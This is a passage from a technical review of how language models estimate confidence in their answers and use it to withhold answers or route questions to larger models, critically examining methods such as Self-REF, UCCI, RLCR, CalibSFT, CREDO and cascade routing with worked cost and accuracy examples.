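Their results for chest X-ray findings look more dramatic, with AURC falling from 0.247 to 0.013, but AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. An AURC of 0.013 requires the model to get fewer than about 16% of the findings wrong, while 0.247 implies at least about 25% wrong unless the ranking was worse than random. Much of the improvement must therefore come from fewer errors.

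### The gap from a perfect ranking

If calibration doesn't improve the order, something else has to. Rabanser and Papernot start from the perfect-ordering bound, the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give at each level of coverage. They trace the gap between this bound and a model's actual accuracy to five sources:

- Label noise: some questions have no certain answer given the information available, so even the best possible model would get some wrong.
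- Model capacity: a better model would have got the answer right.
- Ranking error: the system accepts answers that are less likely to be right than some it withholds.
- Sampling noise: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n questions.
- Optimisation and shift: training stopped short of the best solution, or the data have changed since.

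In the kidney example, poor ranking may explain little of the gap between the actual accuracy and what a perfect ranking would give. The model is right on 65% of the 400 questions, so with a perfect ranking every accepted answer would be right at 50% coverage. The actual figure is 76%, which is 24 percentage points lower. If all the answers in a group have the same chance of being right, the best available choice is to accept the groups at 0.95 and 0.70, which gives 78%. Better ranking could then recover 2 points, and the other 22 would require a better model or more informative records.

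Rabanser and Papernot also state a theorem that the gap is never larger than the sum of these terms, but it can fail as printed. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to a set of indistinguishable questions for which "no" is right 60% of the time. At 40% coverage, the bound is 100% and the model's accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 0.6, but the printed terms add up to 0.4. The error is in the capacity term, which compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of "yes". Comparing it with the accuracy of the best possible answer instead would add the missing 0.2. The list of sources is still a useful checklist, but the formula shouldn't be used to account exactly for the gap.

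### What narrowed the gap

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes this work and gives results for three image classifiers on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows the gap averaged over all coverage levels, then the calibration error.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
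| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely narrowed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, narrowed it a little. Of the three methods, averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because the networks disagree more on some questions than on others, which changes how the questions rank by confidence. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 narrowed the gap far more than any of these methods.

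Changes in the data, by contrast, widened the gap substantially. On CIFAR-10, Rabanser reports a gap of 0.004 for clean photographs and 0.106 for the most heavily corrupted ones. The gap also widened when a cancer detector was given tissue images from a different hospital.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of tests on language models, using Gemma 3, an open model from 2025. Increasing the model's size from 4 to 12 billion parameters narrowed the gap on MMLU's academic questions from 0.107 to 0.082. Temperature scaling again improved calibration without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved calibration and narrowed the gap. Chuang and colleagues also found that the best-calibrated score is not always the best one for routing questions.

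With the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to label noise, but the test doesn't isolate noise. Disagreement can also mean that a question is hard, and a model that gets nearly everything right has almost no gap, regardless of its ranking.

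Researchers disagree somewhat about where to look for improvement. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) identifies ranking error as the main obstacle for language models, because larger models and more data already reduce the other sources of error. To test whether ranking can improve, one can train a small separate network to predict the model's errors from the model's internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence score is missing information that could improve the ranking. In Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments, the network did much better than plain and temperature-scaled confidence on CIFAR-100, but had almost no advantage over the ensemble.

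### UCCI: a cascade built on calibration

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about calibration. The task was to extract up to six details, such as the camera, lens and aperture, from search queries in a photo-management system. Of 75,000 labelled queries, Kotte used 22,500 to recalibrate the score, 15,000 to choose a threshold and 37,500 to test the result. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.847, and the larger, with 12 billion, had 0.932. F1 combines the share of extracted details that are right with the share of true details found. The larger model took 142.3 milliseconds per query and the smaller one 47.2, so Kotte counted one query to the larger model as 3.02 queries to the smaller one.

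UCCI averages the margin between the two most likely tokens across the small model's output and subtracts that average from 1. Isotonic regression converts the resulting score into a probability that the output contains an error. The system sends a query to the large model when this probability exceeds a threshold, and Kotte chose the lowest-cost threshold that reached an F1 of 0.91. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, compared with 0.08 for temperature scaling. The reported cost was 2.08, or 31% less than using the large model for every query.

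The calibration figures come from the same 22,500 queries that Kotte used for fitting. As in the kidney example, an isotonic fit can have zero error on its own data, so 0.03 is weak evidence of the error on new queries.

Kotte concludes that calibration is more worth engineering than threshold tuning. The experiment doesn't support this, because every threshold on the recalibrated score routes the same queries as some threshold on the raw margin. The obvious control would be a raw-margin threshold chosen on the same 15,000 queries, but Kotte compares the raw and recalibrated margins only on calibration error, not on cost.

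One rival method applied conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee, to the same raw margin. It ranked the queries in the same order as UCCI, so its higher cost of 2.18 must come from where it put the threshold. Another method used entropy instead of the margin and cost 2.31. Kotte found separately that the margin gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than entropy, so UCCI's advantage over this method comes from the signal, the choice of threshold or both.

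The reported saving is also too high. Kotte's formula assigns a cost of 1 to a query that stays with the small model and 3.02 to a routed one, but the small model has to run on every query to produce the score, so a routed query should count as 4.02. If the system routes a share r of queries, the reported cost is 1 + 2.02r and the full cost is 1 + 3.02r. A reported cost of 2.08 implies that r is about 53%. The next table applies the same correction to all four methods at an F1 of 0.91.

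| Method | Reported cost | Implied routing rate | Full cost | Saving over the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 | 13.4% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 | 8.5% |
| Learned threshold, as in FrugalGPT | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 | 5.5% |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 | 2.0% |

The saving falls from 31% to about 13%, and Kotte's 95% confidence interval of 27–35% becomes roughly 7–19%. UCCI is still the cheapest of the four. In general, the saving is 1 − 1/k − r, where k is the large model's cost divided by the small one's and r is the routing rate, so the correction matters less when the price difference is larger. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one and the routing rate stayed the same, the saving would be about 37%, compared with the 42% Kotte reports for that case.

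A confidence threshold suited this task because queries that were hard for the small model were hardly any harder for the large one. The large model's F1 was 0.928 on the routed queries and 0.932 overall. The small model's F1 varied with the kind of detail, from 0.96 on focal lengths to only 0.68 on lenses. UCCI uses one curve for both, so a lens query and a focal-length query with the same margin get the same estimated chance of error, which may be too low for the lens query.

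### Good calibration on average, poor calibration for a group

Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, all with a score of 0.90. It is right on 92% of the 950 patients with common conditions and 52% of the 50 with rare ones. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. A threshold of 0.8 accepts every answer, including 24 wrong ones among the 50 rare cases. Recalibration based on the score alone can't separate the rare cases from the common ones, because all the scores are the same.

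Correcting a model's average confidence can make it more overconfident on the cases it often gets wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was underconfident overall. In most of the test conditions it was right every time, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. But when a case of moderate Alzheimer-type decline also had signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Recalibrating on all the cases together would probably raise its confidence scores everywhere, including on this case, where they were already too high. Nine trials are too few to measure the size of the problem.

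Good ranking within a rare group doesn't guarantee usable answers either. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was badly overconfident on rare diseases, although its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. It was right on about 4% of these cases, so even a perfect ranking could give at most 43% accuracy at 10% coverage. Calibrated probabilities would at least have shown a doctor that most of the answers were wrong. Frontier models were right on 15.8% to 22.4% of the rare cases, so with a perfect ranking they could reach 100% accuracy at the same coverage.

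Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for the same problem in intensive care. They trained classifiers, not language models, to predict 25 conditions from patients' records and chest X-rays. The main classifier, MedFuse, had an average calibration error of only about 2 percentage points. Its AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher predicted risk than one without it, was 0.739. When the system withheld its most uncertain predictions, its AUROC fell to an average of 0.705 across all levels of coverage. Temperature scaling left this average at 0.705. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.764, even though the average calibration error more than doubled to 4.9 points.

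The researchers blame severe miscalibration for the less common conditions, and the evidence partly supports this explanation. For a rare condition, nearly all the predicted risks are below 50%, so the most uncertain predictions are for the patients at highest risk. Withholding these predictions removes the positive cases that are easiest to recognise, which can lower the AUROC even if the risks are accurate. Sending those patients to a doctor may be what a hospital wants. The researchers also measured calibration separately for patients with and without each condition. If five in 100 similar patients have a condition and the model gives each of the 100 a 5% risk, it is perfectly calibrated, but it will look far too confident when measured only on the five who are ill.

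A hospital can avoid this difficulty by checking groups it can identify before knowing the answer, such as children, patients from one ward or cases where the model proposes a rare diagnosis, and fitting a separate curve for each. Unlike a single increasing curve, separate curves can change the order of questions from different groups. In the example with 1,000 diagnoses, they would lower the scores of the rare diagnoses to 0.52 and raise the others to 0.92. If the hospital passed the 50 lowest-scoring cases to a doctor, the doctor would then see 24 of the model's 100 errors, compared with about five if the hospital picked 50 cases at random because their scores were identical.

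The number of marked cases limits how precisely accuracy can be estimated. When accuracy is near one half, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 rare cases and about 17 with nine, the number in the dementia example.

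## Training a model to mark its own answers as confident or not

Recalibration corrects the values of a score but usually leaves the questions ranked in the same order. A developer who can fine-tune the model may also be able to improve the ranking by training the model to judge its own answers. Chuang and colleagues trained models this way using Self-REF, short for Self-Reflection with Error-based Feedback. It adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, CN for "confident" and UN for "unconfident", and trains the model to end each answer with one of them.

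### How Self-REF works

The method has five steps:

1. The original model answers every training question, and the developer checks the answers against the known ones.
2. The developer adds CN to the end of each right answer and UN to the end of each wrong one.
3. If there are too many wrong answers, the developer keeps only a share α of them.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on these marked answers. When an answer is wrong, the model learns only from the marker and not from the answer itself.
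5. In use, the model writes an answer, and the system reads the probabilities of the two markers as the next token. The confidence score is P(CN) / (P(CN) + P(UN)).

The fourth step, called gradient masking, stops the model from learning its own mistakes. For a right answer, training minimizes −log P(answer | question) − log P(CN | question, answer). For a wrong answer, it minimizes only −log P(UN | question, answer).

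Suppose the hospital's small model output "yes" for an old record, and a doctor marked this as wrong. The training example is the record, the "yes" and UN. Training makes UN more likely after that "yes", without making the "yes" itself more likely. If the model correctly output "no" for another record, training makes both the "no" and the CN after it more likely. Later, the fine-tuned model outputs "yes" for a new patient, with a probability of 0.558 that the next token is CN and 0.342 that it is UN. The score is 0.558/(0.558 + 0.342), or 0.62. This is below the hospital's threshold of 0.8, so the system defers or rejects the question.

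Ideally, the confidence score matches how often the original model was right on similar training questions. Dropping some of the wrong answers from the training data inflates the score. If a fraction α of them is kept, an answer with a chance p of being right gets a score of p/(p + α(1 − p)). Chuang and colleagues dropped wrong answers in only two of their eight combinations of model and question set, both with Mistral-7B. Their published counts imply that α was about 0.4 for one of these, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about 0.71. The order of the answers stays the same, but a threshold based on how bad a wrong answer is compared with not answering would accept too many of them.

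Training took little compute. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Each training set had between 3,395 and 10,000 questions, and each run took about four hours or less on a machine with eight A100 processors.

### Routing to Llama-3-70B

Chuang and colleagues routed the least confident answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to Llama-3-70B. The table gives the lowest routing rate at which each system roughly matched the accuracy of Llama-3-70B alone. For comparison, the third column uses token probabilities from a Llama-3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned without markers.

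| Questions | Accuracy of Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B, token probability after fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, Self-REF | Mistral-7B, Self-REF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.9% | 90% | 39% | 70% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 78.1% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.9% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 62.2% | 80% | 40% | 70% |

Self-REF also outperformed stated percentages, a yes-or-no confidence question and token probabilities from the original model. The time per token fell by a factor of up to 2.03 (Llama-3-8B on MMLU), though by only 1.25 for Mistral-7B on MedQA. These figures fit a total of about 0.03 seconds per token for the small model on every question, plus another 0.292 seconds for each routed question. They therefore include the small model's work on routed questions, which Kotte's cost figures left out.

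Part of this success may come from fine-tuning only the small models. The comparison with token probability partly controls for this, because the Llama-3-8B in that comparison was also trained on the task. Self-REF had to route far fewer questions than token probability did on MMLU and MedQA, which suggests that the markers helped, but the difference on GSM8K was only five percentage points.

The combined system was sometimes more accurate than Llama-3-70B alone. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning gave the small model knowledge it lacked. This seems doubtful, because the model learned to write only answers that its original version had already got right. More likely, fine-tuning made it more reliable on familiar types of question. The researchers' other explanation, that the two models make different mistakes, is also plausible.

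Llama-3-70B may also have been an unusually easy model to match. The ratios of CN to UN in the training data imply that Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning, correctly answered 74% of the training questions from MMLU, 82% from GSM8K and 73% from MedQA. These figures are as high as Llama-3-70B's test results on MMLU and GSM8K, and 11 points higher on MedQA. The comparison is rough because the training and test questions differ, but a much larger model from the same family should not do worse on medical exams. Either the training questions were easier or the test setup understated the larger model's ability. If the two models were really this close, a system could match the larger one without being especially good at choosing which questions to route.

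### Missing answers, new subjects and confident mistakes

Chuang and colleagues tested rejection on MMLU and OpenbookQA. Self-REF separated questions with no correct option from intact ones better than the other scores did, for both small models and at every threshold, although the training included no questions without a correct option.

This test counts withholding a wrong answer to an intact question as a false rejection, so even a perfect detector of errors can't reach an AUROC of 1. If a model gets 70% of the intact questions right, a score of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one has an AUROC of only 0.85. A score that detected missing options but no other errors would have an AUROC of 1.

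Gradient masking improved routing for both models on OpenbookQA, the only set on which the researchers tested training without it.

The paper also tests whether the markers work on unfamiliar questions, by training on OpenbookQA and testing on MMLU. Mistral-7B had to route 75% of questions to Llama-3-70B to match its accuracy, compared with 70% after training on MMLU. The paper calls the loss slight, but for Llama-3-8B the share routed rose from about 40% to 70%. At 70%, the system saves about a fifth of the larger model's time instead of half. A hospital would probably need to train on its own records, with several thousand answers graded by doctors.

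Three MMLU examples show how the markers succeed and fail. Llama-3-8B wrongly answered that female catheters are longer than male ones, but marked the answer as unconfident, and Llama-3-70B corrected it. On a question about the fewest clock cycles a processor needs for a calculation, Llama-3-8B chose 7 instead of 6 and marked the answer as confident, so the system would have kept the error. It also marked a correct answer about Henry VIII's church as unconfident, but the only consequence was an unnecessary call to the larger model.

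Confident mistakes were most typical of computer science, physics, microeconomics and jurisprudence, while international law was among the subjects where answers were typically confident and correct. A score that works in one branch of law may therefore not work in another. The paper gives no error rates by subject, so it doesn't show how large these differences are.

### Calibration figures that don't fit together

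For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, Chuang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.040 and a Brier score of 0.320, which seem incompatible. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap between each confidence score and the accuracy of the answers that received it, which can't exceed the calibration error of 0.040. The second is the variance of right and wrong answers around that accuracy, which is at most 0.25. The Brier score should therefore be no higher than about 0.29. Sorting scores into bins can raise this limit a little, but only if higher scores within a bin tended to go with less accurate answers.

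The paper doesn't explain how the Brier score or cross-entropy was calculated. Both may have been calculated from scores rounded to 0 or 1. If 32% of the rounded scores were wrong, the Brier score would be 0.320. If the software also capped the penalty for each error at 36.04, a common limit, cross-entropy would be 0.320 × 36.04, or 11.53, close to the reported 11.534. But rounded scores would also have a calibration error of 0.32, so the reported calibration error of 0.040 must have come from different scores.

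The GSM8K results (a calibration error of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400) and some of the other methods' results have the same problem. The routing results don't depend on these figures. But the paper also uses the figures to argue that the best-calibrated score isn't always the best for routing, and they are weak evidence for that.

### Choosing before answering

Self-REF's markers describe the original model's answers, but fine-tuning may change which questions the model can answer. Yang and colleagues measured this effect in models that learned to decide, before writing an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it. They had each original model try every training question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They repeated the attempts after training to see which questions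 each model could solve.

Models trained only on the labels "solve" and "delegate" kept, on average, 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Training them to write an explanation before the label preserved between 83% and 91%, and reinforcement learning preserved all of it. Self-REF may avoid most of this loss because its training data include the model's right answers and because it uses LoRA. In Yang and colleagues' tests, LoRA preserved nearly all of the models' maths ability, though their choices to solve or delegate were less accurate than after reinforcement learning.

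After training, the model's choices to solve or delegate were about as good as those based on confidence in a finished answer. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which gives equal weight to questions the model should solve and those it should delegate. For Qwen3-4B on maths, reinforcement learning scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five full answers and 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer. The main advantage of the training is that the model can choose without solving the problem first, using only about 151 tokens, including the explanation.

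When Qwen3-4B chose which maths questions to delegate to the much larger Qwen3-235B, their combined accuracy was 80%. Alone, Qwen3-4B got 69% right and Qwen3-235B got 86%. Delegating the same number of questions at random gave 72%. Each model's choices also reflected its own abilities. On programming problems, they tracked its success rate more closely than an unrelated model's, even though the training had covered only maths or science.

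The label "solvable" is generous for maths, since a model that succeeds once in five attempts will usually be wrong on a single try. A hospital would need a stricter definition. A model that only outputs "solve" or "delegate" also gives the operator no threshold to adjust.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, usually learn through reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

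R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong one loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating confidence p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

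Some rewards for calibration still have this problem. One example uses a logarithmic penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, then scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty has to be bounded to avoid this, as the squared penalty is.

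Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, was trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs the model needed had been removed. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and calibration error (ECE) on questions of this kind, along with averages over six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
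|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the calibration reward had the lowest calibration error, but the ordinary model's answer probability ranked its answers slightly better. A system that sends a fixed share of familiar questions to another model would therefore gain little from the calibration reward. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration reward was clearly better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with at most 0.60 for the scores in the table based on ordinary training. In a second experiment on maths, the separate classifier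 ranked answers to familiar questions much better than the calibration reward (0.78 compared with 0.67), but it required a second large model.

The trained model also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Removing the analysis cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113 and raised the calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The model remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

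### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes, and models tend to write the same few. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from each of three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and high values were common even when the answer was wrong.

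The training signal for each confidence value is provably proportional to how often the model writes that value. If a value would suit a hard question but the model writes it only 1% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts. Qwen3-8B trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues therefore only partly learned to adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the question. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

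Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence in each answer with the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right answer gets a confidence of 0.80 and each wrong one gets 0.30. Because 61% of these values would be exactly 0 or 1, the researchers pick 349 examples for each of 100 values. As in Self-REF, the model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

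CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened the ranking of answers by confidence on unfamiliar tasks, where AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Combining it with reinforcement learning worked better. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, adding CalibSFT raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths and from 0.694 to 0.713 on eight sets of general questions. Calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the general questions. Adding CalibSFT also improved the average results of four other reinforcement learning methods, and accuracy rose slightly.

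Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning without CalibSFT improves calibration but worsens ranking, because AUROC fell during training. On the test sets, however, the same kind of training raised AUROC on maths from 0.719 to 0.824. The training curves probably look worse because most of these methods discard questions that the model answers correctly on every attempt or on none, leaving only those that are hardest to rank. CalibSFT does improve ranking, but the methods it builds on ranked better than the training curves suggest.

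### What CalibSFT adds to routing

Wang and colleagues also used the trained versions of Qwen3-8B to decide which of 4,828 maths questions to route to Qwen3.7-Flash, a stronger model. They chose each threshold with a statistical test meant to keep accuracy less than 2 percentage points below that of routing every question. The next table compares the four methods they tested. RLCR is from Damani and colleagues, and the other three are variants that also train stated confidence.

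| Reinforcement learning method | Routing rate | Routing rate with CalibSFT | Larger model's tokens saved | Tokens saved with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 45.9% | 39.2% | 23.3% | 36.1% |
| ReDoubt | 43.1% | 36.3% | 27.1% | 42.1% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 51.2% | 0.6% | 33.1% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 43.5% |

All the systems were about as accurate as Qwen3.7-Flash alone, which got 82.6% right. The token savings are smaller than the share of questions kept, presumably because the routed questions are harder and need longer answers. The savings figures also exclude the tokens that the small model spends on every question.

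The largest improvements probably come from having more thresholds to choose from. CoCA and DCPO without CalibSFT each routed exactly the same share of questions whether the permitted loss was 1 point or 2. Their scores took so few distinct values that moving to the next lower threshold would have accepted a large group of answers at once and exceeded the limit. The gains of about 7 percentage points for RLCR and ReDoubt better indicate how much improved ranking contributes.

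The task was also fairly easy. Qwen3-8B's results on the separate question sets imply that it would get roughly 78% of the 4,828 questions right alone, so routing had a gap of only about 5 points to close. The researchers didn't compare their systems with random routing.

CalibSFT also uses more compute than its short training time suggests. The fine-tuning took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for a run of reinforcement learning, but generating 50 answers to every training question took another 147. This more than doubles the total compute for a first model, though a developer can reuse the answers for later runs. Generating ten answers per question would take about 32 GPU-hours.

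### Bringing back the marker

A model that writes its confidence as text has to pick one number, even if it is undecided between several. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a pair of markers like Self-REF's, used within reinforcement learning. Its method, CREDO, calculates a confidence score from the relative probability of the two markers. It trains this score directly towards the average of the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts. The reward for correct answers works as usual, except that answers with surprising results, such as confident mistakes, count for more.

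Qwen3-8B was trained separately on maths and programming. The table compares CREDO with RLCR when the system answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about.

| Method | Maths accuracy at 50% coverage | Usable thresholds, maths | Programming accuracy at 50% coverage | Usable thresholds, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 98.6% | 372 | 88.5% | 932 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 15 | 80.9% | 12 |

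CREDO also made the model itself more accurate, so better ranking explains only part of the difference in accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler change that requires no retraining. They averaged all the confidence numbers a model might write, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one it wrote. For example, a model that puts 70% probability on "0.9" and 30% on "0.6" gets a score of 0.81. On maths, this raised the AUROC of a model trained only for correctness from 0.775 to 0.864, and that of RLCR from 0.831 to 0.852. With this averaging, the calibration reward no longer gave an advantage in ranking answers, although RLCR's scores were still somewhat better calibrated. CREDO ranked answers better than either, with an AUROC of 0.933 in one training run.

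A developer who can see token probabilities should therefore try the weighted average before doing any new training. If the model returns only text, the developer has to use the confidence score it writes, and training with a calibration reward is then more likely to be worthwhile.

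## Passing low-confidence questions to a stronger model

In Self-REF and most of the other systems described so far, the small model answers every question, and a larger model also answers if the small model's confidence is low. A router instead picks a model using only the question. Which design is better depends largely on how much the small model's answer helps predict whether a larger model is needed.

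### Before or after the first answer

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question, the larger one costs 10, and 30% of questions go to the larger model. A router costs an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7 units per question. A cascade costs 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4 units, because it runs the small model on every question. The difference is the routing rate times the small model's price, so it matters most when the two prices are fairly close, as they were in UCCI. Deferred queries also wait for both models, which took about 190 milliseconds instead of 142 in UCCI.

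In return, a cascade has more information than a router. A router for the kidney audit might learn that long records are difficult, but it can't use the small model's confidence on a particular record. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of a group of records and the larger one on 92%. Running the small model costs 0.02 per record and running the larger one costs 0.10, where 1 is the loss from a wrong answer. The small model is worth 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 per record and the larger one 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82, so a router sends the whole group to the larger model.

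Suppose that, after answering, the small model gives a confidence score of 0.95 on half of these records and 0.25 on the other half, and that both scores are accurate. A cascade keeps the small model's answers for the first half and defers the second half to the larger model. If the larger model is also right on 92% of the deferred records, overall accuracy is 93.5%, the average cost is 0.07, and each question is worth 0.865, which is more than with the router. But if the score were 0.60 on every record, the cascade would defer them all and each question would be worth only 0.80, because the cascade would add the cost of running the small model without using any of its answers.

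Having the model answer first doesn't always help much in deciding whether to delegate. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to choose between solving and delegating maths questions, and its judgments before answering were about as good as those based on other confidence scores after answering.

A router can also learn from models' confidence during training, so that it doesn't need to measure confidence when it routes a question. For *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025) collected several answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B to each of about 12,000 questions. For each question, they labelled the model with the lower semantic entropy as the better choice, or recorded a tie if the two models' entropies were close. They then trained the router to predict these labels from the question.

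They measured what share of questions had to go to GPT-4 to recover half the performance gap between the two models, which takes about 50% with random routing. The best of their four router designs for each task needed 27% on open-ended conversations, 42% on school maths and 38% on academic questions. No single design was best on all three, so a developer who had to pick one in advance couldn't count on these figures. On the conversations, the worst design needed 61%.

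### Combining a router with a cascade

A system doesn't have to use only one of these designs. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, start with a router that picks the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost,

where λ is a weight chosen so that average spending stays within a budget. With two models, this is the optimal deferral rule again. A cascade can then be treated as a series of routing decisions. After each answer, the system chooses between stopping and running one or more of the remaining models.

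Cascade routing combines routing with cascading and removes the fixed order of models. At each step the system compares every set of models that includes the ones it has already run. A set's cost is the sum of its models' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of its best answer. If the winning set includes models that haven't run yet, the system runs the cheapest of them, updates its estimates and compares again. It can therefore skip a model, start with the largest, or go back to a cheaper one if the large model's answer looks bad. With 11 models there are 2,048 possible sets, but the system can rule out many of them. If one model lowers the value of a set, no larger set containing that set can be the best choice.

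Dekoninck and colleagues prove that cascade routing is optimal for a given budget, but the proof treats the estimates at each step as fixed. This limits the result, because the method counts the cost of every model in a set even though the system may stop early. In the kidney example, the set of both models is worth 0.935 − 0.12 = 0.815 before any model has run. That is less than the 0.82 for the larger model alone, so the method goes straight to the larger model, although starting with the small one is actually worth 0.865. The theorem allows a different λ at each step, which can correct this mistake. Halving the weight on cost at the first step makes the set worth 0.875 and the larger model alone worth 0.87, so the system starts with the small model.

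The paper also gives three conditions under which a plain confidence threshold is as good as the optimal cascade. Each model's cost must be the same for every question, the estimated quality of the models not yet run must also be the same for every question, and a chain of models must be exactly as good as its last model.

To see how much the estimates matter, Dekoninck and colleagues used RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 models to questions from seven benchmarks. They simulated estimates by adding random noise to the true quality and cost. The table gives the area under the curve of quality against cost, in percent.

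| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of the best models for the price | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Router | 83.3 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 84.5 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Optimal cascade | 84.5 | 75.1 | 70.3 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

Cascade routing beat the next best strategy by 1.7 to 2.8 points here, and by as little as 0.4 points when only three models were available. Better estimates improved results much more than a better strategy did. Cascade routing gained 12.8 points when the noise in the estimates went from high to low, and with high noise both kinds of cascade did worse than the random mix.

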